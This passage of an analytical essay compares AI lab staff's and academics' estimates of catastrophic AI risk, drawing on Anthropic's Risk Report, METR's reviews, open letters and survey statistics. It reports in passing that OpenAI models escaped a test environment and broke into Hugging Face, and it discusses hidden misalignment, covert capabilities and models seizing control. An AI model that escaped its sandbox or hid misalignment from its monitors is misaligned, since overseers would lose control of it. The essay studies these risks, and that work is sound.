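The better defence of lab staff's estimates is that people in the field were saying the same thing long before they had products to sell. Axios makes this point by listing Hinton, Musk and Amodei. The 26% median from Bensinger's six OpenAI respondents is stronger evidence than Leike's and Bengio's figures from 2023, because the respondents answered anonymously and before ChatGPT existed. Hubinger came to Anthropic from MIRI, where high estimates of risk were normal and no product depended on them.

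This reply doesn't fully answer the charge of marketing, because a company can still benefit from an old belief by deciding when its staff may voice it. But if staff exaggerate in public for marketing, they should give lower numbers in private. The few private figures available, from Bensinger's survey and Gladstone's interviews, aren't obviously lower, though both groups were small and probably more worried than their colleagues.

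Lichtenberg also asked why this warning spread when earlier ones hadn't. Coxon's post passed 100 million views within days, while Leike's May 2024 post about resigning from OpenAI had 6.1 million, and Mrinank Sharma's post about leaving Anthropic's safeguards team in February 2026 had about one million. Lichtenberg suggested that anger over data centres had made the audience receptive, and that an "availability cascade" may have followed, in which a claim seems more plausible because people keep hearing it. Since a cascade can amplify true and false warnings equally easily, the number of views doesn't show whether Coxon is right or how many lab employees agree with him.

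### Why a company can call today's risk low

Less than four weeks before Hubinger's post, his employer published a 186-page assessment that put the risk from its models at "low". The two judgements need not contradict each other, because they cover different AI systems.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) covers the models that the company had in mid-July, including one that it used only internally. The section on misalignment builds its case in steps:

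- The models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, the skills they would need to do serious harm unnoticed.
- The misbehaviour that Anthropic already knows about can be expected to do little harm.
- It is very unlikely that a model has severe, pervasive misalignment that the company has missed.
- Monitoring and other safeguards would probably stop most of the harm that remains.

Anthropic considers it only "somewhat likely" that the safeguards would prevent a catastrophe if a model did have hidden, pervasive misalignment. Its conclusion therefore depends heavily on the models being limited and mostly well behaved. Anthropic lists as a limitation that the relevant abilities and tendencies could change suddenly as models grow. According to a security blogger's reading, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the rating for misalignment was "very low" in the previous edition.

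METR reviewed this section in October. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agreed as a best guess that the risk was low, mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They gave much less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training, called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and weren't confident that the company's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one.

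That reason for agreeing stops applying as models improve. A lab researcher could accept all of METR's review and still be alarmed about 2030. In an invented example, a researcher puts the chance of a catastrophe from this year's models at 0.1%. She also thinks there is a 50% chance that some company will build superintelligence within ten years, and a 22% chance that it would then kill everyone. Her ten-year estimate of extinction is about 11% (0.5 × 22%), roughly a hundred times her figure for this year's models.

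The scope also differs. Anthropic assessed its own models, whereas Hubinger's estimate covers AI built by anyone, including rivals with weaker precautions.

Hubinger was one of two internal reviewers of *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), which found a "very low, but not fully negligible" risk that the company's deployed models would contribute to a later catastrophe by acting on their own. According to The Rundown AI's *Anthropic exit raises doubts about its safety message*, he explained after his 2026 post that he still considered current models low risk but was worried about future systems that improve themselves.

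A "low" rating may not last long. In November METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models had been low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) reported on the same day that Anthropic was developing its systems twice as fast as a year before. Ajeya Cotra, who has worked on forecasting AI risk for years, goes further in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026). She argues that there are no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might try to seize control, and that it is hard to put a confident limit on the risk even a few months ahead.

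Jurkovic and colleagues describe METR's review as relatively lightweight, and they worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or removed passages but did neither. The reviewers made only small changes after Anthropic's comments and kept their conclusions.

### Who gets asked, and who answers

Interviewers ask chief executives, prize winners and people who have just resigned about catastrophic AI risk because they are known to have something to say about it, whereas survey teams choose people without knowing their opinions. An engineer at Meta or a professor of robotics who thinks the subject is silly will probably never be asked about it on a podcast.

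Many people who are asked decline to give a number. Hassabis refused in 2025 because a figure would imply a precision that nobody has. Snoswell and colleagues report that when The Conversation asked five experts whether AI was an existential risk, three said no. A list of percentages can't include a plain "no" or Newport's flat denial that the labs can build superintelligence, so such lists tend to leave out people who reject the premise. In these examples, those people are mostly outside the labs.

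The most widely shared record of these estimates is a list kept by PauseAI, which campaigns for a halt to the development of the most powerful AI. Its volunteers collect figures from interviews, podcasts and posts, and rank well-known people by percentage. The list includes LeCun's very low figure, so PauseAI doesn't simply leave out people who disagree with it. The list's weakness is that it reduces a conversation to one number.

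Lists have commonly shown Christiano at around 50%, for example, but his blog post of April 2023 gave three figures: a 22% chance of an AI takeover, a 20% chance that most humans die within ten years of the arrival of powerful AI, and a 46% chance that humanity irreversibly damages its future within those ten years. His estimate looks similar to Hinton's if a compiler uses either of the first two figures, and about twice as high if the compiler uses the third.

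Growiec and Prettner (2026) write in *The Economics of p(doom)* that p(doom) typically means the probability of human extinction within the 21st century, either overall or conditional on transformative AI arriving. Applying this definition strictly would exclude the figures from Amodei, Bengio and Leike and leave very little to compare.

Lists of estimates can also mislead by pairing an old estimate with the person's current employer. Leike gave his estimate of 10% to 90% while at OpenAI and joined Anthropic in 2024, so a list that shows him as an Anthropic employee wrongly suggests that he gave it there.

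### How far the two sides overlap

The lab figures run from 10% to 90%, or from 10% to 25% without Leike's very wide range. The academics Hinton and Bengio give figures between 10% and 20%. So there is no visible gap between labs and universities among people who are known for worrying about AI risk and give a number, though differences in the outcomes and deadlines they are estimating could hide one.

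LeCun is the exception, because he was both a professor and a Meta employee. His estimate is close to zero, so it lowers the bottom of whichever group's range includes him. If he is counted as lab staff, the lowest estimate in the table comes from inside a frontier lab. Either choice changes the comparison more than anything Hubinger wrote.

The famous academics are also poor representatives of academics. Hinton's and Bengio's estimates are well above the 5% median for academics in AI Impacts' 2023 survey, and Amodei's and Hubinger's are above the identical median for industry. None of the four is on the fringe, though, since more than a third of respondents answered 10% or more. With so few people, the choice of whom to compare determines the result. Amodei and Hinton both come from the more worried half of their field, while Hubinger and LeCun are the pair most likely to show a huge gap.

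### Reasons to name a high or a low number

Critics argued in September that a high estimate helps sell AI, because a product that might end the world must be powerful. But Anthropic can point to decisions that cost it money. In October 2026 Amodei listed some in reply to the policy advocate Nathan Calvin, including support for California's SB 53, a safety law for AI developers, and strict biological safeguards on Anthropic's models. Mowshowitz (2026), a commentator who is often critical of the company, accepts in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* that these came at substantial cost but thinks outside pressure forced some of them. Calvin listed evidence on the other side, including about $500 billion in computing deals and heavy spending on using AI to speed up AI research. Costly precautions are decent evidence that Amodei is sincere about the danger, but they can't show whether he believes the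 probability is 25% or 5%.

Commercial interests can also favour a low estimate. In 2024 Meta gave away its most capable models, and rules written by people who feared extinction would have threatened that strategy. LeCun's view suited his employer, as Amodei's suits Anthropic, which markets itself as careful. This is not evidence that either man is dishonest, because people tend to work for companies whose outlook they share.

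The legal reasons mostly favour saying less. A company that sells shares to the American public must describe the serious risks to its business in a prospectus, and investors can sue if it misleads them. State of AI's *Anthropic Spent Five Years Warning That AI Could Kill Us* pointed out this difficulty three weeks before the prospectus was due. A chief executive who has said 25% in an interview can't easily let the company describe the danger as remote in its prospectus. Saying "serious" instead of giving a percentage avoids the problem. The chief executives gave no numbers in their September statements, which fits this explanation, but Altman had avoided percentages and Hassabis had refused to give one well before any prospectus.

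Reputation matters to lab staff and academics in different ways. Coxon claims that executives soften their words in the press, which implies that a high number makes a leader sound like a crank. Axios illustrates this by comparing a 10% p(doom) to a head of safety at Boeing announcing before take-off that the next generation of aircraft had a one-in-ten chance of ending in catastrophe. Many people outside the labs took Hubinger's post for a blunder, which suggests that researchers who discuss such odds every day can forget how they sound.

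Hinton's departure from Google is the best evidence that a job can restrain what people say, because he said he left to speak freely about the risks. Yet even in retirement, with no employer to protect, he gave 10% to 20% in public while privately inclined towards something above 50%. He was making allowance for colleagues who disagreed with him, and any academic or lab employee who does the same will give a public number closer to everyone else's than their own estimate is.

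## Lab employees' signatures on open letters

Altman isn't known for giving a percentage and Hassabis has refused to give one, but both signed a May 2023 statement about the risk of human extinction from AI. Open letters include the views of people who avoid giving numbers, and of hundreds of engineers whom no one has interviewed. But they reveal less about each person than a survey does, because everyone who signs endorses the same words. Nobody records who read a letter and decided against signing.

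### The extinction statement of 2023

The Center for AI Safety released its one-sentence statement on 30 May 2023. The signatories agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should rank with pandemics and nuclear war as a priority for the whole world. According to the Center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), the organisers verified signatories by email or personal contact. The release lists executives from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and Microsoft among the signatories and notes that Meta's leaders had not signed.

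The Center for AI Safety publishes the employer of each person who signed its *Statement on AI Risk* (2023). The table gives hand counts for about the first 376 names on the list as it stood on 31 May 2023, and for about the first 690 in a 2024 copy. The few people who named both a university and a lab count under the lab.

| Employer | 31 May 2023 | 2024 copy |
|---|---|---|
| Universities | 255 | 385 |
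| Google, including DeepMind | 38 | 86 |
| OpenAI | 15 | 29 |
| Anthropic | 10 | 15 |
| Meta | 0 | 2 |
| xAI | 0 | 2 |
| Microsoft | 2 | 7 |
| Everyone else | 56 | 164 |

Academics outnumber lab staff by nearly three to one in the later list. That doesn't mean they were more worried, because there are far more academics in the world and the Center hasn't published how many people it approached in each group. Anthropic was two years old in 2023, so its 15 signatories could easily be a larger share of its staff than the 385 academics are of university staff. The academics also include philosophers, physicists and a professor of art, so they are a different population from the AI researchers whom Grace and colleagues surveyed.

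The count of signatories is more useful against the charge that the labs were using the statement to get rules that would keep out smaller rivals. In a forum thread called *Statement on AI Extinction Signed by AGI Labs, Top Academics*, one commenter replied that most signatories were academics, who wouldn't have this motive. Another thought professors had a different motive, because talk of extinction can distract from present harms that they contribute to and could address.

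The two signatories from Meta were a research scientist and a director of marketing science. A commenter on the same thread wondered whether company policy had stopped Meta employees from signing, or whether the organisers had few contacts there. Either would explain the low number of signatures as well as widespread scepticism among Meta's staff would.

Signing didn't always mean accepting the word "extinction" either. Bruce Schneier, a security expert at Harvard, later wrote on his blog that he had focused on the comparison with pandemics and nuclear war rather than that word.

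### What the signatories of "Pacing the Frontier" asked for

Three years later, lab employees wrote to the US government as a group. They published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) on 28 July, shortly after OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*, the nonprofits Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI helped organise the letter.

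The signatories write that the leading companies think they could be close to automating AI research. They see "a real risk" that AI will advance "beyond our ability to understand or control the resulting systems". Since no company or country wants to slow down alone, they ask Washington to back joint work with other countries on ways to "deliberately pace" automated AI development, without asking anyone to slow down now.

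The letter gives no probability and does not mention extinction. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, Mowshowitz argues that leaving out extinction helped the letter succeed, because people could sign "without having to endorse a particular view of the risks we face". Nate Soares of MIRI complained that the phrase "emerging risks" could be taken in two ways. He suspected that the public would think of models that escape from their test environments, while the signatories had in mind machines that replace humanity. If Soares is right, the letter understates what many signatories fear. But an employee who fears only cyberattacks could sign it just as sincerely, so the number of signatures doesn't show how many employees expect a catastrophe.

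The official page listed 1,171 employees on 29 July. Notebookcheck's *OpenAI and Anthropic staff ask Washington to slow AI down* later reported more than 1,290, and SmarterX, an AI education company, more than 1,300. The best breakdown by company comes from the GitHub user akrolsmir (2026), who copied the public list on 28 July, when it had 1,134 entries. Of these, 533 were from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta. The other 18 were mostly from smaller companies such as Thinking Machines and Inherent.

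Several of the signatories run research at their companies:

- Jakub Pachocki, chief scientist, and Mark Chen, chief research officer, at OpenAI
- Jared Kaplan, chief science officer at Anthropic
- Shengjia Zhao, chief scientist at Meta AI
- John Schulman, chief scientist at Thinking Machines
- Edward Hughes, chief scientist at Inherent

Dario Amodei was the only chief executive of a large lab on the 28 July list. Tantum Collins, who runs Inherent, had also signed. SmarterX names Ilya Sutskever, chief executive of Safe Superintelligence, and Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, as later additions.

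### Dividing signatures by headcount

Anthropic had 533 signatures and OpenAI had 330, but the difference is larger as a share of staff because OpenAI is almost twice as large. Andrew Trask, an AI researcher, took headcounts from LinkedIn on the day the statement came out, and Mowshowitz reproduces his figures. The rates below divide the number of signatories on the copied list by those headcounts.

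| Company | Signatories, 28 July 2026 | LinkedIn headcount, 28 July 2026 | Share who signed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 533 | 5,567 | 9.6% |
| OpenAI | 330 | 10,473 | 3.2% |
| Google | 191 | 10,219 (Google DeepMind only) | 1.9% |

Trask's own rates are slightly higher, at 9.8% for Anthropic and 3.3% for OpenAI, because he counted signatures by searching the web page for each company's name, which may also pick up mentions in the comments.

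The Google row is the least reliable. The 191 signatories gave "Google" as their employer, and some worked outside the lab, including in the company's cloud business. Dividing them by Google's entire workforce of well over 150,000 would give a rate of about 0.1%. The right figure for the lab is between that and the table's 1.9%, and probably close to 1.9%, since many of the signatories have research titles.

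The headcounts include salespeople, lawyers and recruiters, who are less likely to sign a statement about automated research. Some did sign, among them an Anthropic recruiter and an Anthropic account executive. Nobody has published comparable headcounts for research staff, so the next step uses invented shares. Suppose that 60% of Anthropic's employees and 30% of OpenAI's do research or engineering, and that 90% of the signatories at each company come from that group. The rates become:

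- Anthropic: (0.9 × 533) ÷ (0.6 × 5,567) = 480 ÷ 3,340 = 14%
- OpenAI: (0.9 × 330) ÷ (0.3 × 10,473) = 297 ÷ 3,142 = 9%

Both rates rise, but Anthropic's is now one and a half times OpenAI's instead of three times. The rates would be equal only if the research share at Anthropic were about three times that at OpenAI. That seems unlikely, so Anthropic's researchers probably signed at a higher rate, but the size of the difference depends on the research shares, which nobody outside the companies knows.

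Mowshowitz also thinks the organisers concentrated on senior people. A far larger share of the famous names signed than the 4% Trask calculated for the three companies combined.

### Employers and colleagues

The Next Web reported in *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* that Anthropic and OpenAI both officially endorsed the statement. In Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), Altman says that OpenAI helped shape the statement's wording. Employees at those two companies could sign knowing that their employer agreed, and those at Anthropic could see their chief executive's name on the list. Signing therefore carried little professional risk, and some employees might even have felt that they ought to sign.

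Signatories could add comments to the list, and 70 of the 1,134 did. Only 4% of Anthropic's signatories and 5% of OpenAI's commented, compared with 8% at Google and 23% at Meta (14 of 62). The companies that had endorsed the statement had the lowest rates. One plausible reason is that people at Meta signed only if they felt strongly enough to explain themselves, whereas some at Anthropic signed because it was easy. If so, Anthropic's high signing rate partly reflects the company's approval of the statement, and comparing it with Meta's would exaggerate how much more worried Anthropic's staff are.

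Even with official support, 267 of the 1,134 signatories (24%) kept their names off the list. They may have been more wary of the press, future employers or the government than of their managers.

An employee's decision also depends on what colleagues have done. At least 1,134 of the statement's roughly 1,300 signatures were in place on the first day, so the organisers had collected most of them before the public saw it. Schulman wrote that he had signed because the statement "helps establish common knowledge" about the possible need for coordination. Jeff Klingner, an engineer at Google, thought that slowing down would become possible once people at every lab could see that the others wanted it too. Google and OpenAI employees had the same aim in an earlier letter on military uses of AI. According to TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter*, they wrote that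 the government's pressure "only works if none of us know where the others stand".

This purpose makes the signatures poor evidence of independent opinion. Unlike a survey respondent, who sees nobody else's answer, the thousandth person to sign has seen 999 others do it, which may have persuaded or reassured that person, or made them feel left out.

### People who didn't sign

Altman was not among the signatories listed on 28 July, though his company had helped with the wording and he told reporters the next day that pacing AI was "in everyone's interest". Hassabis was not listed either, although Stephanie Chan of Google, who signed, named him as a public supporter of having the ability to slow down. Mowshowitz noted that xAI was the only company conspicuously absent. Its head, Elon Musk, has publicly put the risk of AI catastrophe higher than most published researchers do.

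The same people also sign some texts and not others. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, called on labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The letter attracted more than 30,000 signatures, including those of Bengio, Russell and Musk. Altman, Hassabis and Amodei did not sign it, but all three signed the extinction statement two months later. This was probably not because they had become convinced of the danger in the meantime, but because signing the letter would have meant supporting a halt to their own companies' training of more powerful models, while the statement did not commit them to any specific action.

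Some lab researchers signed the pause letter. An early, unverified copy of the signatures, *List of Signatories in the Letter* (2023), includes Victoria Krakovna, a research scientist at DeepMind. She had also co-founded the institute that wrote the letter, so she is not a typical lab employee. Struckman and Kupiec (2023) interviewed early signatories for *Why They're Worried* and found that many did not agree with every line of the letter.

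In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". Eleven were from OpenAI, according to a Guardian report quoted in *OpenAI and Google DeepMind workers warn of AI industry risks*. They wanted companies to stop using confidentiality agreements to silence criticism about risk. The Hill reported that six of them stayed anonymous. Those six included all the signatories who still worked at OpenAI. The number of signatures is a poor measure of concern at the two labs, because the signatories were describing pressures that would have kept others from signing. Daring Fireball's *Open Letter From AI Researchers* (2024) quotes their argument that such agreements left current and former employees among the few people able to hold the companies accountable.

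The Future of Life Institute went further in October 2025, calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public strongly supports it. Hinton and Bengio signed the call, but the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and Meta did not.

Lab leaders have signed letters that named a danger or asked governments to prepare, but not letters that called for halting their own work. Their absence is some evidence of their companies' plans, but little evidence of how dangerous they think AI is. Ordinary employees have further reasons not to sign, such as not wanting to involve the US government or finding the text too weak.

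Employees worried about catastrophic risk can be overrepresented among a letter's signatories even if most of them don't sign. Suppose a lab has 1,000 employees, 300 of whom put the risk of catastrophe at 10% or more. If 20% of those 300 and 6% of the other 700 sign a letter, it has 60 signatures from the worried group and 42 from the rest. The overall signing rate is about 10%, close to Anthropic's. Worried employees make up 59% of the signatories, about double their share of the company, but 240 of the 300 haven't signed.

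A list of signatures can miss many people. Less than two weeks after the statement came out, 1,334 Anthropic employees answered a company poll about the future of AI, two and a half times as many as had signed the statement on its first day.

The signatures on different letters also can't simply be added up, because some people signed more than one. Krakovna signed the pause letter, the extinction statement, "Pacing the Frontier" and, as an individual signatory, an appeal for international "red lines" on AI. At least ten of the 29 OpenAI signatories in the 2024 copy of the extinction statement also signed "Pacing the Frontier". By then, four of the ten, including Jan Leike, worked at Anthropic.

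### What signatories wrote in their own words

The 70 comments give a better idea of what people at the labs believe than the 1,134 names do. None contains a percentage. Five refer directly to humanity's survival or to existential risk, and a sixth, by Alex Zhao of OpenAI, to the "general disempowerment of humanity". The rest are mostly about the speed of progress, competition between companies or the need for international rules.

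These four lab employees were among the most alarmed. Elizabeth Edwards-Appell, a manager at Anthropic, called the industry's attempt to build things smarter than people without knowing how to control them "objectively, an insane and suicidal thing to do". Leo Gao of OpenAI compared self-improving AI to a runaway nuclear chain reaction. Micah Carroll, who works on misalignment at OpenAI, thought an international slowdown or even an indefinite ban might soon be urgent. Michael Tontchev, who leads work on safety evaluations at Meta, expected superhuman AI within three to ten years and didn't think the means of controlling it were on track to be ready.

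Others who signed the same text had much milder views. Jeremy Hadfield of Anthropic doesn't consider the current pace dangerous yet. Nate Kratzer, a data scientist at Meta, thinks good outcomes are the most likely, but that the risk of catastrophic ones is high enough to take seriously. Danny Sawyer of Google warned that slowing AI down could do more harm than good, but signed because a planned attempt would be better than a panicked one. An anonymous Meta employee thought people had exaggerated the hacking abilities of frontier models and was mainly worried about attacks on hospitals and schools. Anthropic's 533 signatories include both Hadfield and Hubinger, who is much more worried.

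Two comments are second-hand impressions of what people in the industry believe. An anonymous Anthropic employee wrote that the debate inside the companies is whether AI will be "advancing itself past our control in two years or four". Jon Wolverton, an engineer at Google, wrote that most industry leaders have "an uncomfortably high probability" that things could go terribly wrong. Employees can easily misjudge their colleagues' views, as the respondents to Berg and colleagues' survey did.

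Only 6% of the signatories volunteered comments, so the comments can't show how common each view is. Dividing them by company doesn't help much either, because staff at each of the four big ones wrote both alarmed and moderate comments. The comments can still be used to correct claims about what the signatories want. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) quotes Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who said of the many signatories he had talked to that "they don't want a pause". That may be true of most of them, but David Clyde, who works on pretraining at OpenAI, wrote that he was "quite afraid" of every path he could see without a negotiated slowdown in the near future.

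## Sampling, nonresponse and the coding of affiliation

Surveys, like open letters, miss the views of people who were not invited or did not respond. Researchers must also decide which respondents count as lab staff. Sampling, nonresponse and this classification can each create a false difference between labs and universities or hide a real one.

### Who receives an invitation

Grace and colleagues could reach roughly 85% of the conference authors in their sampling frame by email. People who had recently changed institutions are probably overrepresented among the rest, because a university address often stops working when a PhD student leaves for a company.

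The frame also left out lab staff who do not publish, which matters more here. Labs keep much of their work on new models confidential, and many of their engineers have never written conference papers. Suppose a lab has 1,000 technical staff, of whom 200 published that year. If 20% of those authors and 40% of the other 800 put the risk of catastrophe at 10% or more, the true share at the lab is 36%. A survey of the authors would give 20% even if all of them replied. The survey could instead overstate the share if most non-authors were product engineers who rarely think about the subject.

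The LEAP panel's industry list came closer to a proper frame, but only 3.5% of the people on it completed a survey.

Surveys of safety researchers usually depend on personal contacts, as Bensinger's did in 2021. If one lab's contact forwards a survey to a broad discussion channel and another's sends it to six close colleagues, the answers may differ even if researchers at the two labs hold similar views. Such surveys are also most likely to miss people with weak ties to the safety community, who may well be less worried about AI risk. Surveys of summit attendees draw on a still narrower group, because the organisers choose whom to invite.

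The Harvard event of 11 March 2026 shows how much the sampling frame can change a survey's result. Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, gave a talk based on his book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Before the talk, attendees estimated the probability that AI would cause human extinction or similarly severe disempowerment. Grace and colleagues had asked published AI researchers nearly the same question.

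| | AI researchers, 2023 | Harvard audience before the talk, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Respondents | 1,321 | 89 |
| Median | 5% | In the 40–60% range |
| Mean | 16.2% | 50.5% |

About 180 people attended, and 129 of them (72%) answered before the talk, nearly five times the response rate of the AI Impacts survey. The published figures cover the 89 who also answered afterwards. The audience selected itself by choosing to spend an evening on a talk with that title, so the high response rate did not make it typical.

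The organisers had publicised the talk mainly to Harvard's Faculty of Arts and Sciences and a bookshop's mailing list, and only eight of the 89 respondents were faculty members or academic researchers. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports that the 25 respondents with university ties did not differ significantly from the other 64. People who already knew the arguments also did not start out more worried than newcomers. That is a sign of selection, since people in the AI Impacts survey who had given the subject little thought gave a median of 5%.

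Changes in wording and in AI itself between 2023 and 2026 presumably explain part of the gap. But anyone who sampled academics from that hall and lab staff from a conference list would find the academics about ten times as worried.

### What a 15% response rate leaves open

In 2023, 15% of the people with working addresses replied to the AI Impacts survey, and 38% of respondents gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 10% chance. Call those people worried. For every 1,000 invitations:

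- 150 people replied, and 57 of them (38%) were worried.
- 850 people did not reply, and nobody knows what they thought.

If none of the 850 people who didn't reply was worried, the true share was 57 in 1,000, or 5.7%. If all of them were, it was 57 + 850 = 907 in 1,000, or 90.7%. The gap between these limits is 85 points, the same as the share who didn't reply, so sending more invitations at the same response rate would not narrow it. The median could be anywhere from 0% to 100%, because most people didn't reply.

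Both extremes are very unlikely. For 5.7% to be right, every worried person must have replied but only 93 of the 943 others, so worried people would have replied at ten times the rate of everyone else. For 90.7% to be right, they would have replied at about one-sixteenth the rate of everyone else.

A smaller imbalance is easier to believe. Let *p* be the true share of worried people, and suppose they reply at twice the rate of others. For every reply from an unworried person there are then 2*p* ÷ (1 − *p*) replies from worried people, so their share of the replies is:

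2*p* ÷ (2*p* + 1 − *p*) = 2*p* ÷ (1 + *p*)

Setting this equal to 0.38 gives 2*p* = 0.38 + 0.38*p*, so *p* = 0.38 ÷ 1.62, or about 23%. In the group of 1,000, that means 57 of 235 worried people replied (24%) and 93 of the 765 others (12%). The same method works for other ratios:

| Worried people's response rate, relative to others | True share of worried people |
|---|---|
| Half | 55% |
| The same | 38% |
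| Twice | 23% |
| Three times | 17% |

A comparison between groups is biased when worry about AI risk affects response rates differently in each group. Suppose that 25% of lab staff and 25% of academics are worried, and that worry doesn't affect whether academics reply. If worried lab staff reply at twice the rate of their unworried colleagues, because they want outsiders to know, 40% of the lab's respondents will be worried. If they reply at half the rate, because they fear a leak, the figure will be 14%. A survey could therefore show lab staff to be much more or much less worried than academics even though the two groups hold the same opinions.

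Anthropic's staff poll of August 2026 had a higher response rate than most surveys of researchers. It received 1,334 answers, equal to about 24% of the 5,567 employees LinkedIn showed in late July. If the company had included a question about catastrophe, the lowest and highest possible results for the whole staff would still have been 76 percentage points apart, because the employees who didn't respond could have given any answer.

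### What the usual checks can rule out

The AI Impacts team did more than most survey teams to check for nonresponse bias.

Comparing response rates between groups is one check for nonresponse bias. Besides the shortage of industry researchers, Grace and colleagues found that women were 66% as common among respondents as among non-respondents, and that people in Asia were 84% as likely as average to reply. Reweighting the answers to correct for these imbalances would change the results only slightly. Women were only about a tenth of the sample, and respondents who had studied in Asia gave higher risk estimates, so AI Impacts argues that an even response from Asia would have made the results slightly more alarming. The comparison can therefore rule out a large error from gender or region, but it can't show whether the industry researchers who replied were more worried than those who didn't.

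Rewards attract people who have no strong feelings about the subject. If people who reply only for money give the same answers as those who reply for nothing, opinion probably doesn't drive participation. AI Impacts suggests a stronger test, in which some people are paid much more than $50 and the effect is estimated. Fifty dollars for 15 minutes is generous for a PhD student but probably less tempting to a senior researcher at a frontier lab, so the reward may have been least effective for the group that matters most here.

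The invitation's wording was vague, but it included the organisers' names and links to earlier surveys, so some recipients could have guessed the topic. In 2022 Grace sent versions with different logos, including those of Oxford and MIRI, and each had a response rate of 8% to 9% before the reminders. She says this was not a careful experiment, but she thinks she would have noticed if MIRI's name had attracted many more people.

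In 2023, 3,270 people opened the survey and 492 of them answered nothing. Those 492 saw at most three pages, and only the third mentioned extinction. If all of them were unworried, counting them would lower the worried share from 38% to 32%. If all of them were worried, it would rise to 47%. So people who left because of the questions can't have distorted the result very much. This calculation leaves out about 15,200 others, 82% of those with working addresses, who never opened the survey.

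Some non-respondents may have declined on principle. AI Impacts mentions a tiny informal poll which suggested that about 10% of non-respondents might have declined because of their opinions, a figure it considers too high. Even if the figure were right and all of those people were unworried, the share would fall only to about 35%, assuming that the remaining non-respondents resembled the respondents, which nobody can check.

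Researchers usually use late responders as a proxy for people who never reply, because someone who answers only after a fourth reminder almost didn't answer and may resemble those who didn't. The AI Impacts team sent at least four reminders, enough for this comparison. If answers stay the same from the first day to the last, a bias that grows steadily with reluctance to respond is unlikely. But the test can't detect bias from the absence of people who wouldn't respond to any number of reminders, such as Thomas Dietterich, who objected to the questions themselves, or a lab employee who believes that company policy forbids taking part.

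### Medians from six people

A small sample is weak evidence about its population, even with a perfect sampling frame and no refusals. In Bensinger's survey, for example, the six OpenAI respondents' answers about misalignment ranged from 2% to 30%.

If the six were a random draw from a large group of researchers, each would have an even chance of answering below the group's median. The median would lie outside the range of their answers only if all six answered below it or all six answered above it. The chance of that is 2 × (½)⁶, or 1 in 32, so the range from the lowest answer to the highest would contain the median about 97% of the time.

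Dropping the lowest and highest answers narrows the range to the second through fifth answers. This narrower range misses the true median whenever no more than one person falls on one side of it, which happens 14 times in 64, or 22% of the time. Its 78% coverage is well below the usual standard of 95%, so the 95% interval has to be the whole range, from the lowest answer to the highest. For OpenAI's safety researchers in 2021, that is 2% to 30%, which includes both the 5% from the AI Impacts survey and the 25% median of the researchers outside MIRI and OpenAI.

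| Respondents | Interval for the median | How often it contains the true median |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | Lowest to highest answer | 94% |
| 6 | Lowest to highest answer | 97% |
| 20 | 6th to 15th answer | 96% |
| 100 | 40th to 61st answer | 96% |

With five respondents, such as Bensinger's from MIRI, even the full range of answers contains the group's median with slightly less than 95% confidence. With 20, a 95% confidence interval can leave out the five highest and five lowest answers, which matters in a field where one person in any small group may say 90%.

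OpenAI had few long-term safety researchers in 2021, so the six respondents were a sizeable share of them and the interval could be somewhat narrower than this. But the six volunteered, and the calculation accounts only for random sampling error. It doesn't account for people missing from the sampling frame or for worried colleagues who left the employer question blank.

### Who counts as lab staff

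Five of the best-known people in the debate show how hard it can be to sort respondents into groups.

Yann LeCun was both a professor and a Meta employee when he put the risk below 0.01%. He left Meta in late 2025 (Tech Times, *Yann LeCun World Models Bet*, 2026) and now has a start-up, AMI Labs, which isn't a frontier lab. It is trying to build "world models" because he thinks large language models are a dead end (Dina, *A toddler beats ChatGPT*, 2026). In October 2026 he still had "zero concerns" about human extinction (Forlini, *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, 2026). His opinion counted as a lab employee's in 2024 and no longer does, though it has hardly changed.

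Geoffrey Hinton gave both of his BBC estimates after leaving Google. An analyst who codes people by their current post would count him as an academic, while one who codes anyone who has worked at a lab as lab staff would group him with Dario Amodei.

Dawn Song moved from the academic group to the lab group within weeks. In June 2026 she joined Meta's Superintelligence Labs as a vice president of AI research, and a Chinese report of the move, 机器之心's *计算机安全第一人宋晓冬，加入Meta*, described her as a current professor at Berkeley. Days later, Chow (2026) introduced her by her Meta title in *Meta's new AI research chief says agents are next big real-world milestone*, and she signed *Pacing the Frontier* under that title in July. On 2 October, Gold (2026) reported in *Meta parts ways with Virtue AI* that Meta was letting go of the employees it had hired from that start-up in June. Song had founded Virtue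 AI and joined Meta with its team, so anyone coding her affiliation today would need to check whether she still works at Meta.

Boaz Barak appears on the same list of signatories with only "OpenAI" after his name, but he has also been a professor of computer science at Harvard for many years. A survey that drew its academics from university web pages could easily have counted him among them.

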